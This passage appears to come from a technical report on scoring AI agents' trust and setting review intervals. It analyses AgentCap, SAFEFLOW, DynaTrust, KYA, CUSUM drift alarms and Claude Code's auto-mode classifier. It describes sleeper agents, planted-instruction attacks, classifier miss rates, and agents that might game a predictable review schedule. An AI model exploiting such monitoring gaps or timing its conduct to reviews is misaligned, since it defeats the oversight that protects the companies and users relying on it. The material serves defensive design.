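By default, trust t starts at 0.8, the recovery rate r is 0.01 and the decay rate d is 0.3. Three anomalies in a row lower trust to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses write access after the second anomaly, and AgentCap revokes all its permissions and puts it in a sandbox after the third.

Recovery is much slower. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the current score and 1, so the gap halves every 69 normal outcomes. An agent needs 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8 after one anomaly and 129 after three. But an agent with three anomalies is sandboxed, and AgentCap issues no permissions to sandboxed agents, so its score can't recover unless someone releases it.

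The rule can also turn one mistake into a lockout. AgentCap treats its own denials as anomalies, and the paper's sample banking policy requires a trust score of at least 0.8 to send money, which is the score a new agent starts with. One anomaly lowers a new agent's trust to 0.56. If the agent then requests an ordinary payment, AgentCap denies the request, and the denial lowers trust to 0.39. If the agent tries again, it ends up in the sandbox. A company that uses such a rule should not count denials caused only by low trust as anomalies.

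To see how AgentCap responds to drift, suppose that a share p of an agent's outcomes are anomalous and that they occur independently. In the long run, the average score m stays the same from one outcome to the next, so the average gain must equal the average loss:

(1 − p) r (1 − m) = p d m

Solving for m gives

m = r(1 − p) / (r(1 − p) + pd)

If each of Agent A's tasks counts as one outcome, its usual rate of 4 events per 1,000 tasks gives an average of 0.89, and a rate of 8 per 1,000 gives 0.81. If each tool call counts as an outcome instead, its rates of 1 and 2 events per 1,000 calls give averages of 0.97 and 0.94.

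The score varies too much for a difference of 0.08 to be useful. With one outcome per task, its standard deviation is about 0.11 at the usual rate and 0.14 at the doubled rate. A single reading mostly reflects how recently the agent had an anomaly. AgentCap is therefore good at stopping a burst of violations but poor at detecting that an agent's rate has doubled.

It also uses the same parameters for every agent. The refund agents in the earlier example normally trigger 12 events per 1,000 tasks, so their average trust would be 0.73. Under the sample banking policy, they would often be unable to send money even though they were behaving normally.

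Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 settings by changing one parameter at a time:

| Parameter | Values tested | Anomalies before the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate | 0.1 to 0.7, in steps of 0.1 | 10 at 0.1, 5 at 0.2, 3 at 0.3, 2 from 0.4 to 0.6, and 1 at 0.7 |
| Recovery rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 3 in every case |
| Threshold for losing some permissions | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 3 in every case |
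| Threshold for the sandbox | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Starting trust | 0.6 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1 | 2 at 0.6, 3 at 0.7 and 0.8, and 4 at 0.9 and 1.0 |

These results all follow from the update rule. Without recovery, trust after n anomalies is t₀(1 − d)ⁿ, and the last column gives the first n that takes it below the sandbox threshold. The sweep therefore confirms that the software implements the rule, but it can't show which settings are best. Each trial included one legitimate request, and AgentCap authorised all of them, but these are too few requests to estimate how often the rule would restrict a healthy agent over months of work.

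AgentCap reduced the success rate of planted-instruction attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33% to zero on one benchmark and from 12% to zero on another. These results don't show how much the trust score contributed, because AgentCap also checks where the arguments of each call came from and which permissions an agent may hold together.

### Trust as an estimated share of safe actions

Instead of choosing points or decay rates, a company can estimate the share of an agent's actions that are safe. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, which does for a share between 0 and 1 what the Gamma distribution did earlier for an event rate. If it starts with parameters α and β, and the agent then has s safe actions and f unsafe ones, the estimated share is

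(α + s) / (α + β + s + f)

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of estimate. It gives every user, agent and outside source a level that determines which information it may read and act on. An agent that misuses information loses its level. To get a better one, it needs a high enough trust score (the example threshold is 0.98) and the approval of a verifier, which is a separate language model. The score starts from α = β = 1, which treats every share as equally likely, and counts only the last 100 operations.

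SAFEFLOW also weights operations by the sensitivity of the information involved. If all operations counted equally and the score were the mean of the distribution, an agent with 100 clean operations would score 0.990. One violation would lower the score to 0.980, just above the threshold, and two would lower it to 0.971. A new agent would qualify after 49 clean operations. That is lenient, because an agent that violates policy on nearly 6% of its operations, about 15 times Agent A's usual rate per task, could plausibly complete its first 49 without a violation.

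A window of 100 operations is too short for rare events. If each task counts as an operation, Agent A would meet the threshold about 94% of the time at its usual rate and 81% of the time at double that rate. If each tool call counts as an operation, the window covers only the last 72 minutes of Agent A's activity.

Li and colleagues tested ten models in 332 scenarios and report that the rate of unsafe actions, initially between 56% and 79%, fell to zero for every model. Each scenario consisted of an image of a screen and an instruction, so these results provide little evidence about a score that needs a long record.

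DynaTrust applies the Beta distribution to groups of agents that work together. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, designed it to catch sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger activates them. A small model screens each message between agents, and other agents vote on the doubtful ones, with more weight for the votes of trusted and confident agents. The verdict then changes the sender's trust:

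safe: α increases by ω

unsafe: β increases by ωΨ

trust = α / (α + β)

The factor ω is larger for critical tasks, and Ψ makes an unsafe act count more than a safe one. The paper says only that Ψ is much greater than 1. DynaTrust isolates an agent whose trust falls below a threshold, such as 0.3.

Suppose Ψ is 10 and ω is 1. If a share p of an agent's interactions is unsafe, its trust eventually settles near (1 − p) / (1 − p + 10p). Agent A's trust would settle at 0.96 at its usual rate of unsafe interactions and 0.93 at double that rate. An agent's trust would settle below 0.3 only if more than about 19% of its interactions were unsafe.

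The published rule never discounts old interactions, which is a serious weakness against sleeper agents. DynaTrust starts trust at 1, which corresponds here to α = 1 and β = 0. It would take 12 violations in a row to isolate an agent after 50 clean interactions, and 2,334 after 10,000. The screening and the vote could still block each harmful message, but a sleeper agent could build up so much trust that its score would barely change when it attacked. Multiplying both α and β by 0.99 before each update would solve this, because 21 violations in a row would then isolate an agent however long it had behaved well.

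DynaTrust nevertheless provides the best evidence among these systems that keeping a history helps. Li and colleagues tested it on programming tasks with four agent frameworks and five models, with and without the trust updates. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the updates raised the share of attacks blocked from 80% to 92% and reduced false positives from 6.6% of harmless tasks to 2.4%. Both figures improved in every combination. A stricter system that isolated an agent after one failed check blocked 95% of attacks but flagged 15% of harmless tasks. Under that system, agents completed only 67% of the harmless tasks, compared with 85% under DynaTrust.

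Those tests contained one attack for every five harmless tasks, and the attacks came from a collection of openly harmful requests. A company whose agents trigger 4 events per 1,000 tasks, with most of those events innocent, has much weaker evidence. Even in a case study with 20 attacks in 100 turns, DynaTrust did not isolate the agent until turn 69.

After isolating an agent, DynaTrust replaces it with a copy that has the same role, an empty memory and a clean trust score. This makes sense if the agent's memory was the problem. If the fault is in the model or the prompt, the copy will have the same fault despite its clean score.

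### One day of work under each rule

The table below applies all five scores to the same hypothetical days of work. Each figure is the worst value the score reaches that day. Events are evenly spaced, and a single event falls at the 250th task. Each task counts as one outcome, except the stuck task, which counts as 20. KYA's trust starts at 50 and doesn't recover during the day, and its 24-hour score uses the trust deductions as weights. AgentCap starts at 0.8. SAFEFLOW's operations count equally, and DynaTrust uses the same assumptions as above.

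| Agent A's day | KYA 24-hour score | KYA trust | AgentCap | SAFEFLOW | DynaTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 out-of-scope calls, 500 tasks | 4.8 | 44 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 4 out-of-scope calls, 500 tasks | 7.0 | 38 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 4 out-of-scope calls, 1,000 tasks | 7.0 | 38 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 1 data leak, 500 tasks | 10.0 | 40 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 20 out-of-scope calls in one stuck task | 13.2 | 0 | Sandbox | 0.79 | 0.56 |

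KYA gives the second and third days the same scores, so it doesn't distinguish a doubled event rate from a doubled workload. AgentCap and DynaTrust give those two days slightly different scores. SAFEFLOW gives the first four days the same score because its window never contains more than one event.

Only KYA scores the leak as worse than an out-of-scope call, but its two scores rank the days differently. With these weights, one leak is worse than four out-of-scope calls on the 24-hour score but slightly better on the trust score. The stuck task scores worst under every rule, although it could easily be the most innocent day in the table, which is another reason to merge retries before scoring.

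The rules also differ in ways that a single day doesn't show:

| Rule | Does clean work count? | How long a violation matters | What determines severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| KYA 24-hour score | No | 24 hours | Type of event |
| KYA trust | No | Until time restores the points | Type of event |
| AgentCap | Yes | Its effect halves every 69 normal outcomes | Nothing: every anomaly costs 30% |
| SAFEFLOW | Yes | 100 operations | Sensitivity of the information |
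| DynaTrust | Yes | Permanently, though clean work dilutes it | How critical the task is |

KYA has a separate alert that can catch a sudden flood of events by comparing the number in a minute with the average over the previous hour. But Agent A has no events in about 92% of hours, so an hour is too short a baseline for that agent.

New agents also start with very different scores. KYA gives them 50 out of 100, AgentCap gives them 0.8 and DynaTrust gives them full trust, while SAFEFLOW's starting estimate is 0.5. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also scores agents' trust. According to Quadri, it passes limits on trust down from parent agents to their sub-agents, so an agent with a bad record can't create a fully trusted helper.

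Idle agents are harder to score. KYA raises their trust as time passes, which rewards them for doing nothing. It makes more sense to treat an old record as weaker evidence, so that the estimate gradually returns to the fleet average. If a company instead lowered an agent's trust whenever it stopped supplying evidence of good behaviour, an agent that prepares year-end accounts would return to work distrusted every year.

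The Gamma prior from the discussion of baselines can move an idle agent's estimated rate back toward the fleet average. An agent with 84 events in 7,000 tasks had an estimated rate of 11 per 1,000, in a fleet that averaged 4. The prior counts as 4 events in 1,000 tasks. If the company halves the weight of the agent's record for every idle month, the estimate falls to (4 + 42)/(1 + 3.5), or 10.2, after one month and to 6.4 after four.

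### Giving drift its own term

All of these rules penalise an agent for events that are normal for it. Twelve out-of-scope calls in six days is Agent A's usual rate, but without recovery they would reduce its KYA trust from 50 to 14, low enough to block it. A company can avoid this by separating the events that matter individually from those that matter only when they become more frequent:

risk score = min(100, V + D)

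V contains the points for serious events, such as 20 for a confirmed data leak, and they halve every 30 days. D measures drift. It can be a multiple of the CUSUM, the running sum that grows when daily counts stay well above the baseline. For example:

D = min(40, 4 × CUSUM)

When events occur at Agent A's usual rate, its CUSUM is often zero and rarely large, so routine refusals add little to the score. In the earlier example, six days with 25 events brought the CUSUM to 7.66, which makes D 31. If the agent also had a confirmed leak 20 days ago, V is 12.6 and the risk score is about 43. The point values are illustrative, and nobody has tested this formula.

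The CUSUM is a better basis for D than the ratio of today's count to the baseline, because a daily ratio would keep raising and lowering Agent A's score by chance. For very busy agents, even a 5% rise can be statistically significant, but a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling mostly ignores such small changes. If its reference value follows the workload, D doesn't rise just because the agent has more to do.

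An event such as a leak can count twice, because it adds points to V and also raises the CUSUM. In this example the overlap is at most 4 points, which is small enough to ignore. If D had a larger multiplier, the company could leave serious events out of the CUSUM.

Keeping the terms separate also makes a reviewer's verdict easier to apply. If the drift came from a tightened rule, the company can re-baseline the agent and set D to zero without changing V. If the reviewer finds real breaches, the company adds the points for those breaches to V, where they stay after the rate returns to normal. The reviewer should see both terms as well as the total, because a score of 31 caused by drift needs a different investigation from a 31 caused by two recent leaks.

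### When a score is a probability

In AgentCap, a trust score of 0.8 is the default starting value, not an estimated 80% chance of good behaviour. A score is a *calibrated* probability only if events happen at the predicted rate. For example, among agents given a 10% chance of a serious confirmed violation in the next 30 days, about 10% should have one.

The Beta distribution comes closest to providing a probability. If every operation counts equally and the agent's behaviour is stable, the estimated share of safe operations is also the probability that the next one will be safe. DynaTrust's penalty may well lead to better decisions, but it means the trust score is no longer that probability. With Ψ at 10, an agent that acts safely 99.2% of the time has a trust score of only 0.93. Even an unweighted estimate predicts only whether the monitor will flag an operation, which is different from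 whether a real breach occurs.

Whether this matters depends on how the company uses the score. The company can decide which of two agents to review first as long as the riskier one has the higher score, but it needs a probability to decide whether a review is worth its cost. A $50 review that would prevent a $10,000 loss pays for itself when the chance of that loss is above 0.5%. The company can't tell from a KYA trust score of 38 whether an agent's risk is above that threshold.

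To calibrate a score, the company records every agent's score at the start of a month and then finds out which agents had a serious confirmed violation during that month. It can then fit a logistic curve, which converts a score x into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The company estimates the constants a and b from its data. If a were −6 and b were 0.06, a risk score of 40 would mean a 2.7% chance of a violation, and a score of 80 would mean a 23% chance, almost nine times as high. The company should then check the curve against later months that it did not use for the fit.

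The main obstacle is the small number of serious violations. Suppose 50 agents have high scores and 3 of them have a serious violation within the month. The observed rate is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%. A year of data at the same rate would narrow the range to about 4% to 8% if the months were independent, but they aren't, because many of the same agents appear in more than one month.

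Selective review and blocking can also make the result misleading. If reviewers examine only high-scoring agents, they will miss any violations by low-scoring ones, and the low scores will look more accurate than they are. Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring agents avoids this. If the company blocks every high-scoring agent, it will prevent some of the violations that the score predicted, which makes an accurate score look too high. Blocked agents belong in a separate group because nobody knows what they would have done.

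Quadri calls calibration with real data the most important future work for KYA. His one check uses a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's production database. He reconstructed the agent from public reports, and it received a static score of 91, which is critical. Quadri acknowledges that this is a single data point. Calibration also requires knowing how many agents with similar scores never caused harm, which this check doesn't show.

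KYA makes it hard to reduce a penalty that calibration shows is too large. Customers can increase the package's default deductions, but only an administrator of the whole platform can lower them. This restriction protects against someone weakening the score. After a serious incident, KYA can also propose higher weights for a person to approve. If the data showed that refused permissions predict nothing, a customer would have to persuade the administrator to change the default, or leave those events out of the score.

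## Setting the review interval from the score

With a shorter review interval, reviewers find drift sooner but spend more time on reviews. If drift is equally likely to begin at any moment between two reviews, the average wait until the next review is half the interval. When Agent A's rate doubles, the agent logs 2 more events a day than usual. With a review every 30 days, the average wait is 15 days, during which the agent logs 30 excess events. A review every 7 days reduces the average wait to 3.5 days and the excess to 7 events.

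Reviewing 1,000 agents every 30 days takes about 33 reviews a day, and reviewing them every 7 days takes about 143. A company can instead review the riskiest 5% every 7 days and the rest every 30, which takes about 39 reviews a day.

The mixed schedule helps only if agents with high scores are more likely to drift. If the company spread the same 39 reviews evenly, it would review every agent about every 26 days, with an average wait of 13 days. For the mixed schedule to shorten that wait, the 5% of agents with the highest scores must include at least 18% of the agents that go on to drift. If the top 5% includes half of the agents that drift, the average wait falls to about 9 days. If the score is no better than chance, the average wait is about 14 days, and the company would do better with the even schedule.

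### The cheapest interval

Suppose a review costs c dollars and drift begins on a share λ of days. While it lasts, drift adds Δ events a day, each doing h dollars of harm on average. With an interval of T days, the company pays c/T a day for reviews. Each drift lasts T/2 days on average and so does ΔhT/2 dollars of harm, which gives

cost per day = c/T + λΔhT/2

Lengthening the interval makes reviews cheaper and drift more expensive. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λΔh/2, is zero:

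T = √(2c / (λΔh))

If a review costs $100, the agent drifts once in 200 days, and drift causes 2 excess events a day with an average harm of $50 each, the best review interval is √(200/0.5), or 20 days. The $50 average would fit an agent for which 1 excess event in 100 is a breach that costs $5,000 and the rest are harmless.

| Interval | Reviews a day, 1,000 agents | Review cost per agent per day | Harm per agent per day | Total |
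|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 143 | $14.29 | $1.75 | $16.04 |
| 14 days | 71 | $7.14 | $3.50 | $10.64 |
| 20 days | 50 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 30 days | 33 | $3.33 | $7.50 | $10.83 |
| 60 days | 17 | $1.67 | $15.00 | $16.67 |

The total cost changes little near its minimum. A 30-day interval costs only 8% more than the best interval of 20 days, and doubling the best interval adds just 25%. The best interval is also inversely proportional to the square root of λ, so a fourfold rise in λ only halves it, to 10 days. This helps because a company can only estimate λ roughly from its own reviews.

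The score affects the formula through λ. In the earlier calibration example, an agent with a risk score of 80 was almost nine times as likely to have a serious violation as one with a score of 40. If drift follows the same pattern, the company should review the riskier agent about three times as often, not nine times.

The best interval also depends on the agent's workload and access. If Agent C's rate doubles, it logs 12 extra events a day, which shortens its best interval to about 8 days. A quiet agent that would log only one extra event every five days can go 63 days between reviews. An agent that moves money, with $5,000 of harm per extra event, would need a $100 review every 2 days. It may be cheaper to have a person approve each large payment.

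### Reviews that miss drift

The formula assumes that the review interval is much shorter than the average time between drifts. With a review every 20 days and an average of one drift every 200 days, the chance of drift between two reviews is about 10%, and the formula overstates the harm by only 3%. It would be much less accurate for an agent that usually drifts before its next review.

The interval calculation also ignores drift alarms. The CUSUM described earlier detects a doubled rate in about 7 days on average, often before a monthly review would. Scheduled reviews are mainly for changes that no alarm catches, such as an agent leaking data through an unmonitored channel. If alarms quickly catch three-quarters of drifts, λ for the remaining drifts is a quarter as large and the best interval doubles to 40 days.

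The assumption that a review always finds drift is more doubtful. Suppose each review finds it with probability p, independently of earlier reviews. The average wait to find drift is then T(1/p − 1/2). If p is 50%, the wait averages one and a half intervals instead of half an interval, and the best interval for Agent A falls from 20 days to about 12.

People may well miss more than that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, which asked them to approve its commands. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The 13.6% figure is not a good estimate of p, because Anthropic sells the automated alternative and deciding on one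 command is much quicker than reviewing an agent's log. The decline over a session is more relevant, because reviewers of agents also read many similar, mostly harmless entries.

More frequent reviews can therefore delay detection. If a reviewer finds 80% of drifts with a 20-day interval, the average wait is 15 days. If the company halves the interval to 10 days and the reviewer gets tired and finds only 40%, the average wait rises to 20 days. A company can measure the detection rate, p, by adding a few known violations to the logs and counting how many the reviewers find.

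The formula also works only if each review takes the same amount of effort. If reviewers read every event, a longer interval gives them more to read each time and saves little, so they should read a sample of fixed size instead.

### Switching rules from acceptance sampling

Factories faced this problem long before software did. In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws a random sample from each lot, or batch, and accepts the lot if the sample has no more than a set number of defects. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sets out three levels of inspection and rules for moving between them. The military later withdrew that standard, as Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, recounts, but ISO 2859-1 descends from it. IFS's *Acceptance Sampling*, a software manual, gives the rules of the 1999 ISO edition:

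| Current level | New level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | 2 lots fail out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | 5 lots in a row pass |
| Tightened | Discontinued | 5 lots fail during tightened inspection |
| Normal | Reduced | A switching score reaches 30, production is steady and the responsible authority approves |
| Reduced | Normal | 1 lot fails, or production becomes irregular |

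A good lot adds 2 or 3 points to the switching score and a bad one resets it to zero, so a supplier needs 10 to 15 good lots in a row to earn reduced inspection. The supplier can lose that status after one bad lot.

Inspectors sample every lot at all three levels, but the sample size or the number of defects they tolerate changes. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition of the standard, adds skip-lot inspection, in which some randomly chosen lots from a producer with a consistently good record go through without inspection. This is the closest equivalent of a longer review interval.

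Requiring two failures protects healthy suppliers from bad luck. If a healthy agent fails 5% of its reviews by chance, it has a 23% probability of failing at least one of five but only a 2% probability of failing two or more. But the rule is too slow for agents. A factory may finish several lots in a day, whereas an agent on a 30-day interval can't fail a second review for another month. It makes more sense to shorten the interval after one confirmed violation and require two for a harsher step, such as permanently removing the agent's access.

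The Department of Defense's rules apply to each class of defect separately, and this approach also suits agents' policy violations. A run of clean reviews for refused permissions shouldn't offset a recent data leak.

Other parts of the method need changes. Factory inspectors sample items at random, but a log of policy events contains only what a monitor caught, so reviewers should also read some tasks the monitor didn't flag. ISO intends the method for a series of lots from one producer using one process. An agent with a new model is arguably a new process, so it should lose any extended review interval after the change.

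The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Procedure for Inspection by Attributes* (2000), which is identical to the 1999 ISO edition, is intended to induce suppliers to maintain quality through "economic and psychological pressure". Rejected lots cost a supplier money. An agent loses nothing when a reviewer rejects its work, but the team that built it may need a week for repairs, so any such pressure acts on the team.

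### Control charts with variable intervals

Reynolds, Amin and colleagues varied the time between samples in *X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals* (1988). Their control chart raises an alarm, as usual, when a sample's average falls outside the limits. Otherwise, the next sample comes soon if the average is close to a limit and later if it is near the target. They found this substantially more efficient than a fixed interval. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Variable sampling intervals for control charts using count data* (1988), extended the idea from measurements to Poisson counts.

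Suppose each review covers a sample of tasks that normally contains 2 breaches on average, and 7 or more raise an alarm. If an agent's breach rate doubles, reviews every 10 days take about 85 days on average to raise the alarm. The average falls to about 55 days if the next review comes after 1 day when the sample had 4 to 6 breaches, and after 11.5 days when it had fewer. Reviewers still check an agent with a normal breach rate every 10 days on average. An agent whose rate has risen often has 4 to 6 breaches in a sample, so most of the extra reviews go to agents that need them.

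The variable schedule loses its advantage when the change is very large, according to earlier theory summarised in *A robustness study of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals* (Amin and Miller, 1993). If the first review after the change always raises the alarm, the fixed schedule in this example takes 5 days on average to detect the change and the variable one takes 5.7, because the change is more likely to begin during a long gap between reviews.

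Software can count an agent's events every day with little computation, so there is no reason to vary how often it counts. Reviewers' time is scarce, so a company can instead vary the time between reviews, bringing the next one forward when the CUSUM's running sum is between 4 and 6, below the alarm threshold of 7. On any given day, about 25 of 1,000 healthy agents would be in that range by chance.

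Most of those agents would drop out of the range within a few days, and their review dates would keep moving. *The switching behaviour of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals* identifies frequent switching as a practical complication and reduces it with rules based on several consecutive samples. A simple version for agents is to bring the review forward only after two days in the range.

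### Harrington's model of targeted inspection

Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) explains why a regulator with few inspectors and small fines might still get firms to comply. The regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict one. A firm caught in violation moves to the strict group, where inspections are more frequent or fines are higher. If it passes an inspection there, it has some chance of moving back.

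Suppose compliance costs a firm $10 a month. In the strict group, the firm has a 20% chance of being inspected each month and pays a $40 fine if it is caught violating, so violating costs it $8 a month on average. If it considered only the current month, it would violate. But suppose a clean inspection returns it to the lenient group, where inspectors visit in 5% of months and impose no fine. Then it can comply for 5 months on average until it passes an inspection, and violate for 20 months on average until the next one. That costs $50 over 25 months, or $2 a month, compared with $8 a month for violating indefinitely in the strict group.

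The firm complies in the strict group even though the expected fine there is lower than the cost of compliance. But it violates 80% of the time, because it complies only while inspectors are watching closely.

An agent would respond this way only if it knew its review schedule and acted to influence it. Such an agent would be gaming its reviews, and under the model, a predictable return to light review may lead it to behave well only while under heavy review. The model fits companies that sell agents better than it fits the agents themselves, since companies have costs to weigh. For example, a customer could tell a vendor that a confirmed violation means a month of weekly reviews at the vendor's expense.

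Harrington's argument doesn't require past violators to be worse than other firms, because the threat of inspection is what deters violations. For agents that don't respond to threats, a company needs a different reason to review past violators more often, namely that past violations predict future ones. Each company can test whether they do on its own records.

### A schedule for a fleet of agents

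These ideas suggest a schedule like the one below. The numbers are illustrative, and the combination is untested.

| Agent's situation | Next review |
|---|---|
| A suspected data leak, an attempt to reach another customer's account, or a drift alarm | At once |
| A recent confirmed violation, or a running sum of 4 to 6 for two days | Within 7 days |
| Neither of these | Within 30 days |
| Low workload and no access to anything sensitive | Within 60 days, the maximum for any agent |
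| Any agent, chosen at random | 2 a day across the fleet |

An immediate review is worthwhile even when drift is fairly unlikely. In the earlier figures, drift in Agent A causes $100 of harm a day. If its next scheduled review is 15 days away, waiting could cost $1,500, so a $100 review now pays for itself if the chance of drift is above about 7%. If an agent can do serious damage, the company should also suspend the risky permission until the review is finished.

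The maximum interval ensures that an agent is reviewed even when its score is wrong. If an agent's monitor stops working, for example, the log shows no events and the score looks excellent. The company has to choose this maximum itself. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, in proportion to the risk, but it doesn't set an interval or mention scores for individual agents.

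Random reviews show what the score misses, and their data isn't biased by reviewing some agents more than others. Two a day make 60 a month. If reviewers reliably recognise drift and find none in those 60 reviews, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of its agents have drifted. Sixty reviews are too few to rule out drift in 1% of agents.

If 5% of agents are reviewed every 7 days and the rest every 30, there will be 39 scheduled reviews a day. Random reviews add 2 and false drift alarms add about 1. At an hour each, these 42 reviews would occupy five or six people full time, not counting reviews triggered by true alarms. If the company can't staff that, it should lengthen the intervals openly. Otherwise reviews will queue, and a three-day backlog adds three days to every wait, including for the most urgent cases.

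### When to return an agent to the longer interval

False alarms make it impractical to keep an interval short permanently once the score has shortened it, though that policy looks safest. With a CUSUM threshold of 7, a healthy agent has a false alarm about once in 894 days, so after a year about a third of the fleet would be on weekly reviews without having drifted. The workload would rise from 33 reviews a day to 70, and weekly review would no longer distinguish the riskiest agents.

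If an agent needed five clean weekly reviews to return to the 30-day interval, as in the factory rule, a healthy agent would return after 35 days. Only about 4% of healthy agents would be on the short interval at any time because of a false alarm, and the scheduled workload would be about 38 reviews a day.

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, another inspection standard, requires a supplier to have a clean record and to correct the cause of the defects before returning to normal inspection. For an agent, that means someone has found and fixed the bad memory, prompt or permission. If the cause remains unknown, five weeks without a violation may only mean that nobody has sent the agent the input that triggers the fault.

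The company should also consider how many tasks the agent handles in those weeks. In 35 days Agent A handles 17,500 tasks and would log about 70 events at its usual rate or 140 at double that rate, so the reviewer can easily tell the two rates apart. An agent that handles 50 tasks a day would log about 7 or 14, and it needs a longer trial because even at the doubled rate it has an 18% chance of logging 10 or fewer.

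A company can use RiskGate's tighten-only rule to stop attackers from exploiting automatic relaxation. The software shortens a review interval immediately, but a person must approve any return to the longer one, which the software proposes after five clean reviews and a known repair. With about one false alarm a day across the fleet, that person would have about one such decision a day on healthy agents, which is manageable.

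### How AI agents change their own checking

If a company uses AI agents to check other agents' work, the checkers may change the review interval themselves. Chen (2026) measured this in *Trust Between AI Agents* with a game in which four agents must assemble a four-part password. Each agent knows its own part and can spend a coin to check someone else's. An agent that submits a wrong password is eliminated, and if nobody submits one, the game eliminates an agent at random.

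Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it gave wrong answers. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game, leaving out the games in which the scripted agent was wrong:

| Model | No memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in game 1 only |
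|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable teammate, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. For Opus, the cut is equivalent to a review interval almost four times as long. After one early mistake, GPT-5.1 and Opus checked more over the next ten games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking about as much as it did without memory. Sonnet checked no more than it had with a perfect teammate, so the effect of an early mistake is less general than Chen's summary suggests.

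Chen also reports that clustered failures sustain suspicion far longer than the same number spread apart. When the scripted agent failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at that agent, compared with 24% when the failures came in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Clustering hardly changed the total number of checks either model made.

The samples were small, with 10 runs for each pattern of failures and 5 for the reliable teammate, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never stopped checking, had the worst results, and 99% of its losses came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. Because the game penalized delay, this result is weak evidence against frequent review in a company where an agent can safely wait an hour.

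Still, a company that uses agents as checkers should not assume they will keep to a constant standard. It can set the schedule in ordinary software outside the checking agent and log how many checks the agent performs.

### Repeated denials in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a review trigger that works within a single session. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews potentially harmful actions in place of the user. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in total, control passes to a person, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

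According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. The total number of blocks accumulates through the session and resets only when it reaches 20 and triggers a handover. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. Users can't change either threshold.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

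| Test set | Type of error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed a dangerous action | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Allowed a dangerous action | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from few cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If it is 17% and the errors are independent, an agent that attempts three dangerous actions in a row has a 43% chance of getting at least one through before the handover. The counter therefore limits repeated attempts but doesn't reliably stop the first harmful action.

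If 0.4% of an agent's harmless actions are blocked, it would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions, and would almost never get three in a row if the errors were independent. In practice errors cluster, because an agent that is mistakenly blocked often tries something similar. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. That is a good reason to have a person review the case before lowering the agent's score.

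Nobody is there to take over an unattended run. Anthropic's engineering account says that Claude Code ends the process in that case, but the later documentation says that the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. A company that runs Claude Code overnight therefore can't rely on the limits of 3 and 20 denials to bring in a reviewer. It has to send the denials to its own log and set its own trigger for review, which can also take account of exposure.

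## False positives and how to test a score

Harmless agents also trigger reviews, often because a monitor makes a mistake. Suppose a classifier checks each of Agent A's 500 daily tasks and wrongly flags 0.4% of them. Those errors alone would produce 2 policy events a day, which is Agent A's entire baseline, so the agent may never have broken a rule. Even a reasonably good classifier can have this error rate. Anthropic measured the same rate for Claude Code's classifier on harmless tool calls.

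Steady errors rarely cause alarms, because the baseline already includes them, but they make real breaches harder to detect. If Agent A starts to commit one real breach a day, its daily count rises from 2 to 3. The CUSUM with a threshold of 7 would then take about 25 days on average, or about 25 breaches, to raise an alarm. If the classifier made no false flags, Agent A's baseline would be zero and the first breach would stand out.

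### When the monitor changes

Error rates also change when vendors retrain classifiers or security teams rewrite rules. If the classifier's error rate rises from 0.4% to 0.6%, Agent A goes from 2 events a day to 3 with no change in its behavior, and so does every similar agent that the classifier monitors. In a fleet of 1,000 such agents, the CUSUM would go from about one false alarm a day to about 40. Reviewers who investigated these alarms one at a time could spend weeks finding the same cause again and again.

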